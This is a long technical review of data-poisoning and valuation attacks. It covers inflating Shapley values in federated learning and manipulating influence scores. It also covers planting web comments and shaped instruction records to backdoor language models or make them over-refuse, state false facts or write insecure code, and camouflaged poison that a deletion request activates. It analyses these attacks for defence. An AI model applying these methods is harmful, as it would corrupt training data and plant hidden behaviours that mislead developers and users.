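Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, show how a client can exploit this. Each client's data consists of several blocks. Any linear valuation rule, including leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf, can be written as a weighted sum of the results from different subsets S:

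φᵢ = Σ over subsets S of βᵢ(S) × v(S)

The client can work out the weights βᵢ(S) in advance. When a weight is positive, the client benefits from a better result, so it trains on more data than the server asked for. When the weight is negative, the client benefits from a worse result, so it poisons its data for that run.

Suppose client A has blocks A1 and A2, and client B has one block. The table gives invented accuracy gains, in percentage points, and the Shapley weights for client A.

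| Blocks requested | Honest gain | Weight for client A | Gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | +1/6 | 30 |
| A2 | 20 | +1/6 | 30 |
| A1, A2 | 30 | +1/3 | 30 |
| B | 30 | −1/3 | 30 |
| A1, B | 40 | −1/6 | 10 |
| A2, B | 40 | −1/6 | 10 |
| All three | 45 | +2/3 | 45 |

If both clients are honest, client A's value is 23.3 and client B's is 21.7. In the attack, client A uses both of its blocks when the server asks for one block alone, and poisons its data when the server asks for one block together with client B. This raises client A's value to 36.7 and lowers client B's to 8.3. The attack does not affect the final model, because the clients trained it before the valuation began.

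Truth-Shapley, the paper's defence, first calculates each client's value using only complete datasets. In the example, client A's value becomes

φ_A = ½ v(A1, A2) + ½ [v(all) − v(B)] = ½ × 30 + ½ × (45 − 30) = 22.5

Client A can still change only one result, v(A1, A2). This result has a positive weight in client A's payment, so poisoning would reduce that payment. The guarantee assumes that clients believe their full, honest data gives the best model they can produce. A second Shapley calculation then divides the client's value among its blocks.

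Each experiment had three clients, one of which was an attacker. The attack increased the attacker's Shapley value by 106% to 210%, depending on the dataset and the type of federated learning. These percentages are increases, unlike Wang and colleagues' ratios, so 210% means that the value slightly more than tripled. In that case, the other two clients' combined value fell below zero. The attack didn't change Truth-Shapley values.

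Leave-one-out values rose by as much as 53,265%, mostly because they started close to zero. Values from Beta Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value that weights group sizes differently, were much more resistant, rising by 15.8% in one setting and not at all in the other two.

Truth-Shapley gives up some fairness between individual blocks. It treats equal clients equally, and equal blocks within one client equally, but two identical blocks owned by different clients can get different values. A client could still move value between its own blocks by misreporting the smaller subsets. This wouldn't change its total payment, but it could affect what the server trains on next if the server uses the block values to decide.

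Truth-Shapley also doesn't stop a supplier from using false names. It calculates an ordinary Shapley value for each client, so a supplier that registers its data twice can still raise its payment from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Synthetic data for missing classes

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack, in which one client uses a pre-trained image generator instead of lying about subsets. In each training round, the client generates a few images of classes that are rare or missing in its own data. It adjusts them so that training on them would move the model in roughly the same direction, and by a similar amount, as a normal update. It then trains on a mixture of real and synthetic images and sends the result to the server.

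The experiments used ten clients with uneven mixtures of classes. The attacker was the client with the lowest Shapley value, and the attack moved it from tenth place to between second and seventh across nine combinations of dataset and model. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attacker reached second place and its share of the total value rose from 0.0547 to 0.1682. The change in rank is easier to interpret than the change in share, because the paper says it subtracts the lowest client's value before calculating shares, which should have made the attacker's initial share zero.

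Gao and colleagues also adapted the Shadow and Outlier Attacks to this setting, but they worked less well than synthetic data. In one comparison, the last-placed client rose to fourth place with synthetic data, sixth with the Shadow Attack and eighth with the Outlier Attack. A federated server values a client's whole update, so examples that score highly on their own may not raise the client's score.

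Accuracy fell in six of the nine cases, although the paper describes the attack as preserving it. The largest drop was on FashionMNIST, from 64.45% to 60.07%. In one CIFAR-10 case, accuracy rose from 70.12% to 77.23%. If the synthetic images filled a gap in the training data, the client arguably earned some of its extra credit. A payment rule based on usefulness gives no grounds for rejecting synthetic data just because it was easy to make, although the server's contract could forbid it.

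Discarding unusual updates didn't stop the attack. A standard trimming method identified the attacker with a precision of at most 2%, while picking one of the ten clients at random would have achieved 10%. The attack may have benefited from information that a real client normally couldn't see. As described, its algorithm uses the median of the honest clients' updates as a reference, although the threat model assumes that the attacker sees only the shared model.

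### When the valuer cheats

The party that calculates the values can also manipulate them. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) studied a company that trains a model, calculates influence scores and colludes with a data supplier. The company leaves the data unchanged and applies the influence formula correctly, but it trains the model so that the supplier's example scores higher.

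Publishing invented scores would be riskier than manipulating the model. Genuine influence scores have a regular mathematical structure, so an auditor who can submit test examples could notice that the invented ones don't fit. A manipulated model produces scores that fit the formula, and its predictions are almost as accurate as an unmanipulated model's.

The company finds such a model by searching near the honest model's parameters, increasing the influence of the chosen example and reducing the average influence of every example ranked above it. Yadav and colleagues tried this separately on 50 randomly chosen examples per dataset. When accuracy could fall by at most three percentage points, they moved 64% of the examples to first place on CIFAR-10, 74% on Caltech-101 and 88% on Oxford-IIIT Pet. With no limit on accuracy loss, success rates rose to between 85% and 94%. Simply giving the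 chosen example more weight in training never moved it to first place.

These results cover only linear models trained on fixed features from an existing image network. Manipulating a large neural network would require much more computation. Influence functions are also less reliable for large networks, because the formula assumes that training has reached a unique best solution.

Yadav and colleagues also prove that, for logistic regression and any target rank, there is a combination of training data, test data and example for which no model gives the example that rank or better. The theorem only shows that such cases exist, so a supplier can't rely on it for protection. In the experiments, examples that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were the easiest to move.

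Proposed defenses include requiring a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model honestly, and checking that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. For a small model like the ones in these experiments, the suppliers could also agree on the training code and settings in advance and have an auditor repeat the run. Auditing accuracy alone would miss the manipulation, and influence scores can change even when every prediction stays the same. For example, multiplying all the parameters of a logistic regression model by a positive constant changes the scores but not the predictions. This also matters when developers use influence scores to weight or select training data.

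### Payments outside experiments

These experiments simulated the payments. Gao and colleagues mention hospital consortia, data cooperatives and model marketplaces as possible users of attribution-based payments, and Wang and colleagues cite a proposal for paying royalties on AI-generated music. These examples show who might have a reason to cheat, but not how much money currently depends on attribution scores.

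Data markets can also work without attribution scores. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* lists Big Data Exchange and Qlik Data Market as marketplaces that treated data much like ordinary goods. If a buyer pays a fixed price for a dataset, the supplier can't raise that price by manipulating a score, but the buyer may still pay for copied or useless data.

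## Filtering training data for language models

Developers of language models select data at two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of web pages, and filters discard most of the available pages beforehand. In fine-tuning, the model learns to follow instructions from a much smaller set of records, each pairing a request with an answer. A selector may pick these records from a larger pool. Strangers can add to both pools, since anyone can put text on the web and developers take instruction records from public datasets and outside vendors.

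Poisoned data that passes selection displaces clean data mainly in fine-tuning, because instruction selectors usually can choose only a limited amount of data, while web filters usually keep every page that meets a threshold.

### What web filters measure

Most pretraining data starts as crawled web pages, often from Common Crawl, a public archive. Software extracts each page's main text. Rules then discard pages that are too short, repeat the same text or contain too many symbols, and further steps remove near-duplicates and pages in unwanted languages. Some pipelines end with a quality classifier, a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text the developers consider good.

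Filtering can remove most of the text in a dataset. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), as little as 13% of the data remained after filtering with the rules used to build DCLM-Baseline, a public pretraining dataset. The creators of DCLM-Baseline also removed duplicates and applied a quality classifier.

These steps all measure the form of a page and don't check whether it is true or whether its code works. They therefore stop harmful text only when it is also badly formed.

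### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need a website to get text into a web crawl, because many sites let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this route in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their attacker has an ordinary visitor's access to websites and uses software to post automatically. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect and has no access to the training code, data or model, but can test drafts with public filtering tools. The attacker may want a future model to repeat a claim, recommend a product or simply perform worse.

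Graf and colleagues worked with archived pages and posted nothing on real sites. They searched 181,857 pages for comment sections, replaced the existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented pretraining dataset.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
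| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All five stages | 0.13% |

The last row is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page puts the planted text in the training data. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Most attempts fail at the step in the first row, which doesn't involve filtering. A comment that gets onto a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data.

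The planted text hardly affected the filtering. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5% passed the last three stages, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues don't regard as significant. The filters score a whole page, and a short comment barely changes the score of a long article. This probably also explains why several rounds of rewriting the comments, with feedback from the filters, didn't noticeably help them pass.

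The attacker could not use adverts to add text to the crawl data. Advertisers also place text on pages they don't own, but the researchers found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the data. Browsers load most adverts separately from the page, so a crawler that stores only the page never collects them, although nobody designed this way of crawling as a security measure.

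The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for most attackers because it includes every page with a comment section. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only 23% of these pages accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the estimate to about 0.03%, before allowing for moderators and spam filters. Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. However, an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in the crawl that has a comment section.

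### Counting poison instead of measuring its share

A few poisoned documents that get past a filter matter only if they are enough for an attack to work. Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which implies that poisoning a larger dataset takes more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found instead that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough regardless of dataset size.

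For "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025), researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for a 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack required a fixed share of the training data, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

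Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

If a backdoor needs n poisoned documents in the training data and a filter lets through a fraction q of the attacker's documents, the attacker has to plant about n/q documents.

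| Poisoned documents the filter removes | Documents to plant so that 250 survive |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to write 100 times as many to get the same number through. That could deter someone who writes each document by hand, but perhaps not someone who automates the writing. Collecting more data also increases the number of pages an attacker can reach without increasing the work the attack requires.

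For this kind of attack, the survival rate of poisoned pages is more informative than enrichment, the ratio of poison's share of the selected data to its share of the pool. Suppose poison is rare and a filter keeps 10% of clean pages and 5% of poisoned ones. Enrichment is about 0.5, meaning the filter halves poison's share of the data, but an attacker who plants 5,000 pages still gets 250 of them into training.

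Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 with their own inclusion rate to estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages. An inclusion rate of exactly 0.13% gives about 190,000 pages. But the estimate assumes that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor, which nobody has shown. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish, whereas the comments were a few sentences of fluent prose.

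Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This removes gibberish more reliably than ordinary-looking opinions. When Graf and colleagues tried it, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a jailbreak trigger, which makes a model answer requests it should refuse, survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

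Even a backdoor that gets through pretraining may not last. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean data gradually weakened it. They didn't test whether either backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release.

### How planted opinions affected models

Graf and colleagues did test what happens after instruction tuning, though with smaller models and a different harm. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the increase in percentage points for three of the five model sizes,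 with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning (0.001% / 0.01% / 0.1%) | After instruction tuning (0.001% / 0.01% / 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 / +9.5 / +18.6 | +1.8 / +5.5 / +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 / +15.1 / +19.6 | +4.2 / +2.9 / +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 / +18.7 / +19.0 | +2.3 / +3.3 / +2.6 |

At the lowest share of poisoned data, the effect before instruction tuning grew with model size. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding, because the larger models trained on more data and therefore on more poison in total. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on 260,000 to 290,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences moved by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points.

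Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect in the largest model. The remaining two or three points may be noise, since the test used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of rivals. The main experiment formatted the poison like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily detect. Passages without chat labels worked almost as well before instruction tuning (+18.2 points at the highest share), but had no measurable effect on the largest model afterwards (−0.3).

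These experiments used far more than 250 comments. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training data is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 8 million randomly chosen pages to get that many into the training data. The study therefore doesn't demonstrate a complete attack. Comments can reach the training data, and enough of them can shift a small model, but the shift had nearly disappeared in the largest model that went through instruction tuning.

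### Attempts outside the laboratory

Some people already try to feed bad data to crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced three tools that opponents of generative AI had discussed on Reddit. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can forward crawlers to it. The other two, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, so any effect on training is secondary.

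Some of this output has reached public archives. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three tools: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain. All of them came from sites run by the tools' own developers. Zhang and colleagues also searched two older crawls in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents.

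They then collected fresh output from Poison Fountain and checked it by hand. Of 322 documents, 68% contained a made-up fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. They ran the output through reconstructions of four public filtering pipelines.

| Data | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline | StarCoder2 (code only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% | |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | |
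| Poison Fountain code | | | | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | | | | 95.0% |

The pipelines removed poisoned text at about the same rate as real documentation, or at a lower rate. FineWeb kept 13.0% of the poisoned text but only 0.3% of similar real documentation, largely because of a rule that most words must contain a letter. DCLM-Baseline also rejects 99.8% of legitimate text in the same style, so a developer who saw only its result for poisoned text might wrongly conclude that the filter detects poisoning.

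Zhang and colleagues tested the quality classifier in DCLM-Baseline without the other steps. It scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages from the raw crawl. The rules that run alongside the classifier remove most of that text, but a pipeline that relied on the classifier alone would concentrate this poison.

StarCoder2, which prepares source code for training, let through nearly all of the Poison Fountain code, because almost all of that code is syntactically valid and StarCoder2 doesn't test whether a program does what it should. This result assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, because StarCoder2 takes its data from there and not from web crawls.

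None of this shows an effect on a model. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the output, and they can't tell what commercial crawlers collected or what private filters removed. The 14 archived documents from Poison Fountain are far fewer than the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments also tested backdoors, which respond to one repeated trigger, whereas Poison Fountain scatters unrelated errors. These errors might just act as low-quality data, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining surprisingly resilient to such data.

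### Scores for instruction data

Instruction selectors judge single records, each usually a few sentences to a page long, so an attacker can't hide a payload inside someone else's good article. But the attacker writes the whole record. Ren and colleagues tested six selectors, four of which represent the main ideas about what makes a record valuable.

- IFD, short for instruction-following difficulty, measures how little the instruction helps a model predict the answer. It divides the model's average loss on the answer with the instruction by its loss without it. If the losses are 1.2 and 2.0, the score is 0.6. A score closer to 1 means that the instruction helped less, which IFD treats as a sign of a harder and more useful example.
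- AlpaGasus measures quality by asking a large language model to grade each record.
- DEITA also measures quality, but with smaller models that have learned to imitate such grades.
- LESS measures influence. It estimates how much training on a record would help with a few target examples by comparing gradients, much as influence functions do when they price data.

The other two selectors are BIDS, which uses influence but tries to balance different skills, and InsTag, which looks for records covering varied topics.

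An attacker could exploit each of these scores. IFD can give a high score to an answer that is hard to predict because it's wrong for the request. A quality score can be high for a well-written answer that contains a false claim. Which examples score highly under LESS depends on the target examples the developer chose.

### Utility-hijacking

Ren and colleagues call their attack utility-hijacking because it turns the selector's measure of usefulness against the developer. As in their earlier experiments, the attacker supplies records chosen for their high scores, each carrying a fixed payload. The researchers tested three harms: over-refusal, which makes a model decline harmless requests; false facts, which make it less truthful; and insecure code, which makes it write programs with known security weaknesses.

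In the main experiments, the selector kept the top 15% of a pool, which caps enrichment at 6.67. Poison made up about 9–10% of the pool for the first two harms and 6% for insecure code. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen models on the selected records. MMLU tests general knowledge, and HumanEval tests whether a model's code works.

| Harm | Selector | Enrichment | Change in behaviour | Change in general capability |
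|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | IFD | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% | MMLU 73.2 → 73.0 |
| Over-refusal | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% | MMLU 73.2 → 73.0 |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | Truthfulness score fell 7.2 points | Less than 0.5 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | Truthfulness score fell 0.3 points | Almost none |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | Insecure programs rose from 0% to 56.7% | HumanEval 0.86 → 0.87 |
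| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | No model trained | |

Neither IFD nor DEITA blocked every harm it was tested on. IFD kept about 91% of the over-refusal poison and none of the insecure code, while DEITA kept little of the over-refusal poison and most of the insecure code. LESS strongly favoured over-refusal (5.18) and rejected almost all false facts (0.09).

The definitions of the scores suggest an explanation, though Ren and colleagues didn't test it. A refusal is a surprising answer to a harmless request, so the instruction does little to help a model predict it, and it gets a high IFD score. A quality grader would probably mark the same refusal down as unhelpful. Insecure code follows the instruction, so it is easy to predict and gets a lower IFD score. A grader that doesn't check security can also rate it as a competent answer.

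Shaping the records made a large difference. Without it, IFD enriched over-refusal poison by a factor of only 1.21, close to random selection. Shaping also raised DEITA's enrichment from 0.27 to 0.93, so DEITA went from removing most of this poison to keeping nearly as much as a random draw would. Ren and colleagues call DEITA immune to over-refusal, and the poison did have only a tiny effect on the model, but a better attack might push DEITA's enrichment above 1.

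The insecure-code result appeared in all three training runs, in which models wrote insecure programs for 56, 56 and 41 of 90 test tasks. Models trained on clean data wrote none. The link between selection and harm is less well supported because the researchers narrowed the study to three kinds of weakness after training these models. The enrichment figure therefore applies to the narrower pool, but the models were trained on records selected from the original one.

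A developer who tested only general capability would probably miss all of these attacks. The model that refused 94% of harmless test requests scored only 0.2 points lower on MMLU, presumably because a model has little opportunity to refuse on a multiple-choice test.

### Stronger scorers and smaller attacks

Using a larger model to calculate the scores made the problem worse. When IFD kept the top 5% of a pool with false facts, enrichment was 2.84 with an 8-billion-parameter scoring model, 5.12 with 14 billion and 7.04 with 32 billion. Records shaped with the 8-billion-parameter model still had an enrichment of 7.07 when the 32-billion-parameter model scored them. An attacker may therefore not need the developer's exact scoring model, which the attack on active learning by Zhi and colleagues did require. However, the models compared all came from one family and may score records in similar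 ways.

Enrichment rose further when the attacker supplied less poison, from 7.04 when poison made up 10% of the pool to 12.81 at 0.5%. The smaller attack was more efficient per record, but it left much less poison to train on. Poison's share of the selected data, which is enrichment multiplied by its share of the pool, fell from about 70% to 6%. Ren and colleagues trained no models in this test, so it doesn't show whether 6% would be enough to change a model's behaviour.

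The over-refusal results suggest that a small share of poison in the selected data wouldn't be enough to cause some harms. With DEITA, poison made up about 9% of the selected data, and refusals reached only 1%. With IFD, it made up more than half, and refusals reached 94%.

### What the random draws showed

The control described earlier, which cut refusals from 19% to 1%, replaced LESS's selection with a random draw. LESS enriched shaped over-refusal records by a factor of 5.18 and unshaped ones by 1.85, while the random draw enriched shaped ones by only 1.11, so selection clearly mattered for this harm.

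The gap between the 19% and the 94% for IFD is hard to explain. About half or more of the selected data was poison in both cases, so the amount alone is unlikely to be the cause. IFD may have picked more harmful refusals, or its clean records may have done less to counteract them. A language model judged the refusals, and the researchers didn't record which one, but its verdicts closely matched those of human reviewers in an audit.

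The evidence is weaker for false facts. On a 32-billion-parameter model, training on IFD's selection lowered the truthfulness score by an average of 6.2 points over three runs. Training on the whole unselected pool lowered it by 3.4 points, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. The stricter control described earlier, which held the number of poisoned records at 200, showed no difference between records chosen by IFD and records drawn at random. On a second measure, in which the model wrote its own answers, the random records did slightly more damage (63.1% of answers were truthful, compared with 64.1% for IFD's records).

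For false facts, IFD had no effect beyond letting more poisoned records through, though that can still be harmful. Poisoned records made up 24% of IFD's selection, compared with 9% of the pool. IFD selected 200 of them, while a random selection of the same size would have contained about 75.

When poisoned records teach false facts or refusals, their share of the data probably matters as well as their count. In this experiment, the unselected pool contained 500 poisoned records among 5,500, and IFD's selection contained 200 among 825. The 500 appeared to do less damage than the 200, although the comparison is too noisy to be sure. Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, which clean data rarely contradicts because it doesn't contain the trigger. False facts and refusals have no trigger, so clean records that answer similar questions correctly can counteract the poison.

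### Do quality filters protect?

The usual argument that quality filtering improves safety is that harmful data tends to be low quality. Spam is repetitive, abuse is badly written, and a false answer is a poor answer. Some results support this. Rewriting removed nearly all the random strings in Graf and colleagues' test, AlpaGasus kept only about 3% of the false facts, and IFD kept none of the insecure code. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that quality selection removes much of the overtly harmful data. But some of the highly rated data that remained weakened the models' safety training.

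Quality filters can miss poisoned data when the harm doesn't lower its score. Poison Fountain's code passes StarCoder2's filters because faulty logic doesn't affect the syntax, and planted comments pass web filters because the rest of the page determines the score. In Ren and colleagues' tests, harmful data sometimes scored higher.

What a filter is meant to measure isn't enough to predict whether it will admit or remove false facts. DEITA and AlpaGasus both measure quality, but DEITA increased the share of false facts by a factor of 3.64, while AlpaGasus cut it by 80%. This may be because AlpaGasus used a scorer that was better at detecting false statements. AlpaGasus needed about 14 times as much computing time as DEITA in this experiment. But larger scoring models made IFD more vulnerable to false facts, so a more capable scorer helps only if the score favors accurate examples.

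Protection therefore depends on the combination of filter and harm. A result for one harm is weak evidence about another, so a developer can't call a filter safe in general. Selectors designed for safety may do better, but Ren and colleagues did not test them.

A developer can test a pairing before spending money on training. Ren and colleagues set the cutoff using clean data alone and measured how much of the poison scored above it. The share was at least 59.6% in three vulnerable pairings from the false-fact and code experiments, and at most 0.8% in three immune pairings. Six pairings are too few to establish a general threshold. The test also needs labelled examples of the harm, so a developer can't use it to check for a harm that nobody thought to include.

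## Choosing data for repair and retraining

Once the hospital's engineers know which scans the model misclassifies, they can repair it in three ways. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on failures they have selected, usually mixed with scans it already classifies correctly. They can edit some of its weights directly. Or they can delete the training data they blame for the errors.

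Arachne, a repair tool by Sohn, Kang and Yoo, edits a model's weights. It starts from inputs the model gets wrong and looks for weights that strongly affect the output and also affect the loss on those inputs. A search algorithm then tries new values for these weights to find a combination that corrects the failures without breaking correct predictions. The choice of failing inputs therefore determines which weights change.

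The surest way to delete training data is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Machine unlearning tries to reach nearly the same result faster by updating the trained model. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 survey, lists cleaning up after data poisoning as one use of the technique. Privacy law creates another, because people can ask a company to erase their data. Engineers choose what to delete after poisoning, whereas the person who supplied the data chooses in a privacy request.

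The hospital has to choose when to retrain the model, which data to use, and how to order the examples. To decide when to retrain, it often uses a drift detector, which measures how far recent data has moved from reference data. The training data might include new scans that the model labelled itself with high confidence, and a replay buffer, a small store of old examples that keeps the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. The order is usually random.

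### Poison that a deletion activates

A supplier who can withdraw data can decide when a poisoning attack takes effect. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) add two sets of examples to the training data. The poison set makes the model misclassify a particular target, and the camouflage set cancels that effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks for the camouflage set to be deleted.

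A model with two weights is enough to show the cancellation. Suppose each scan has two features, x = (x₁, x₂), and the model predicts pneumonia when w·x is positive. Let y be +1 for pneumonia and −1 for normal. If training minimises

−Σ y(w·x) + ½‖w‖²

then the best weights are w = Σ yx, so each pneumonia scan adds its features to the weights and each normal scan subtracts them.

The honest data has pneumonia scans at (2, 1) and (1, 0), and normal scans at (−2, 0) and (−1, 1). They give w = (6, 0). The attacker's target is a pneumonia scan at (1, 2), which the model scores at 6 and classifies correctly. The poison is two scans at (0, 2) labelled "normal", and the camouflage is two more scans at (0, 2) labelled "pneumonia".

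| Training data | Weights | Score of the target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scans | (6, 0) | 6 | Pneumonia |
| Honest scans, poison and camouflage | (6, 0) | 6 | Pneumonia |
| The same after deleting the camouflage | (6, −4) | −2 | Normal |

The final model still classifies all four honest scans correctly, so testing it on them would reveal nothing.

Two of the scans in this example must have the wrong label, and a developer could find them by searching for identical images with different labels. Di and colleagues' main method keeps every label correct. The attacker first creates the poison and trains a model on it together with the honest data. They then take images from the target's true class and change each pixel by at most 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so that training on these images moves the model in nearly the same direction as training on the correctly labelled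 target would.

The attacker knows the type of model and can calculate gradients on a trained copy. In most experiments, the victim deleted the data by retraining from scratch, so the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in a fast unlearning method.

For a linear classifier that separated animals from machines in CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 0.2% of the images as poison and 0.4% as camouflage. When each pixel value could change by at most 16, the poison worked in every trial and the camouflage hid it in 70% of them. With a limit of 8, the poison worked in 70% of trials and the camouflage always hid it. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 70% in both cases, but only 40% to 50% when the camouflage used flipped labels instead.

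On the full ten-class task, with about 300 poison and 300 camouflage images, the camouflage worked at least 70% of the time for four neural networks, but only about 30% of the time for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50. These rates count only trials in which the poison worked, and they are rough because each setting had three to ten trials. Di and colleagues point out that an attacker can rehearse. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 89% of the time. Rehearsing helps only if an attempt that works on the attacker's copy of the model also works on the victim's.

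This attack doesn't exploit a scoring rule, because the developer simply deletes what the supplier asks for. The harm comes from the training that follows. A selector that filters the data before training could disrupt the attack, because both the poison and the camouflage have to get through. If it dropped one of the two camouflage scans in the example, the target's score would be 2, which is still correct. If it dropped both, the poison would take effect immediately and no longer be hidden. Di and colleagues found that the attack still worked after some of its images were deleted at random, but a selector that scores images might remove far more of one set than the other.

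### What newer attacks need

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 relax the requirements of *Hidden Poison*, mostly for backdoors. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker creates the poison and camouflage without access to the victim's model. *BadFU* (2025) moves the attack to federated learning, where a malicious client trains on both the poison and the camouflage and later asks the server to forget the camouflage. A fixed set of camouflage images can't exactly cancel the poison's gradients in this setting, because the shared model changes in every round. *BadFU* therefore uses camouflage that carries the trigger's effect across several classes and needs no copy of the shared model.

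Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, went further with an attack that requests the deletion of unaltered images only. During training, the trigger appears on correctly labeled images from both the target class and other classes, so the model links it only weakly to the target class. The attacker then asks the developer to forget the clean versions of the images from the other classes. This weakens the trigger's link to those classes and leaves its link to the target class. On CIFAR-10, attack success rose from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%, depending on the unlearning method.

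Those unlearning methods did more than a normal deletion would. In the 92.7% case, accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 78.8% to zero, whereas a model retrained without a few ordinary photographs of ships can usually still recognise ships. Some of the increase may therefore come from the model losing its ability to classify the forgotten images, which would make them easier to push into another class.

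A supplier can usually delete only records that it submitted. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this limit to the attacker and also required correct labels. They trained one neural network to generate triggers and another to generate camouflage, while simulating the victim's training and the later deletion. Poison made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and camouflage 3%, and the attacker asked for 250 camouflage images to be deleted.

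The table compares this attack with the one by Arazzi and colleagues and with UBA-Inf, a 2024 attack that uses influence functions to design its camouflage. Zhao and colleagues ran all three with correct labels. SISA divides the training data into parts, with a separate model for each, and retrains only the model whose part contained the deleted images. First-Order unlearning adjusts the finished model to increase its loss on the deleted images.

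| Attack | Success before → after deletion, SISA | Success before → after deletion, First-Order |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8.9% → 89.0% | 12.7% → 87.9% |
| UBA-Inf | 14.7% → 89.3% | 17.4% → 54.1% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | 14.3% → 83.5% | 22.8% → 41.7% |

The new attack had the lowest success rate before deletion, which makes it harder to discover early. First-Order unlearning also cut ordinary accuracy from 93.4% to 83.2%. Zhao and colleagues found a comparable drop when they deleted the same number of clean images, so the unlearning method seems to be the cause. A hospital would still notice a ten-point drop, even if it didn't suspect an attack.

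One result in the paper is hard to explain by the removal of camouflage alone. Camouflage at 3% is 1,500 images, so 1,250 remain after 250 are deleted. A model trained from the start with only about 1,000 camouflage images had an attack success rate of just 21.8%, so a model retrained exactly without the 250 images should stay near that level. First-Order unlearning might overshoot and push the model toward the opposite of what it learned from the deleted images. That wouldn't explain the SISA result, since SISA retrains on the remaining data. A full retraining without those 250 images would show how much of the effect comes from deletion itself.

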